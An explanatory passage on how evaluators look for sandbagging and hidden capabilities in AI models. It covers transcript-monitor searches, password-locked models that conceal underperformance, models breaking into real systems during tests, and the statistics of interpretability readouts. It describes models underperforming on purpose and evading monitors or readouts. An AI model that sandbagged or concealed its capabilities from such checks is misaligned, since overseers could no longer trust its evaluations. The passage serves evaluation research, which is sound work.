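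The AI Security Institute looked for sandbagging in its own past tests by using an automated monitor to search the transcripts for models reasoning openly about underperforming, and found none. The Institute considers undetected sandbagging unlikely but says it can't rule it out. The search could find only models that wrote down their intention to underperform. A password-locked model usually doesn't, so the search would almost never detect that sort of concealment, and the null result is very weak evidence against it.

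A search can also miss incidents because it doesn't cover all the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. It had left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

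The second search found all four known incidents, which is a useful but small check on it. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find every one in a random sample of four about 5% of the time. These four were also not a random sample, because Anthropic had already found them by other means.

### Whether better readouts could settle the matter

Reading a model's activations will probably never be enough alone to give an evaluator very high confidence, such as a 99.9% chance of catching a dangerous model. Networks store many features in overlapping directions, current tools leave part of the activations unexplained, and nobody knows how much of a network an evaluator must understand before ruling out a hidden mechanism. One argument for still relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is that a deceptive model can give whatever answer its evaluators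 want, but faking the computation behind the answer seems much harder.

Demonstrating that level of reliability would also be hard. To show a detection rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, an evaluator would have to test 2,995 independently made model organisms without a miss. For a rate of at least 95%, 59 would be enough. The published studies of sandbagging have used far fewer than 2,995 independent models. The organisms would also have to resemble the real case.

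An imperfect readout can still be useful if it catches models that other tests miss. Suppose a readout and an elicitation test each have a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, null results from both lower a 10% probability that the model has a hidden capability to 0.5%. If the two tests always agree, the second adds nothing, and the probability stays at 2.3%, where the first null result left it. A weaker readout can therefore be more useful than a stronger one that misses the same models as the other tests, provided the weaker one misses different models.

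One reply to this modest view is that evaluators sometimes need to look inside the model, because a safe model and a dangerous one might give the same answers on every test. Developers also put great effort into training models to give friendly, reassuring answers. If training puts less pressure on the activations than on the answers, the activations may be more trustworthy.

This is a good reason to record activations, but it doesn't show how often any particular readout would find a hidden capability. Readouts also aren't the only alternative to studying the answers, because an evaluator with access to a model's internals can often fine-tune it too. Activations could also lose their advantage if developers started training models against the readouts, since a model could learn to pass those as well.
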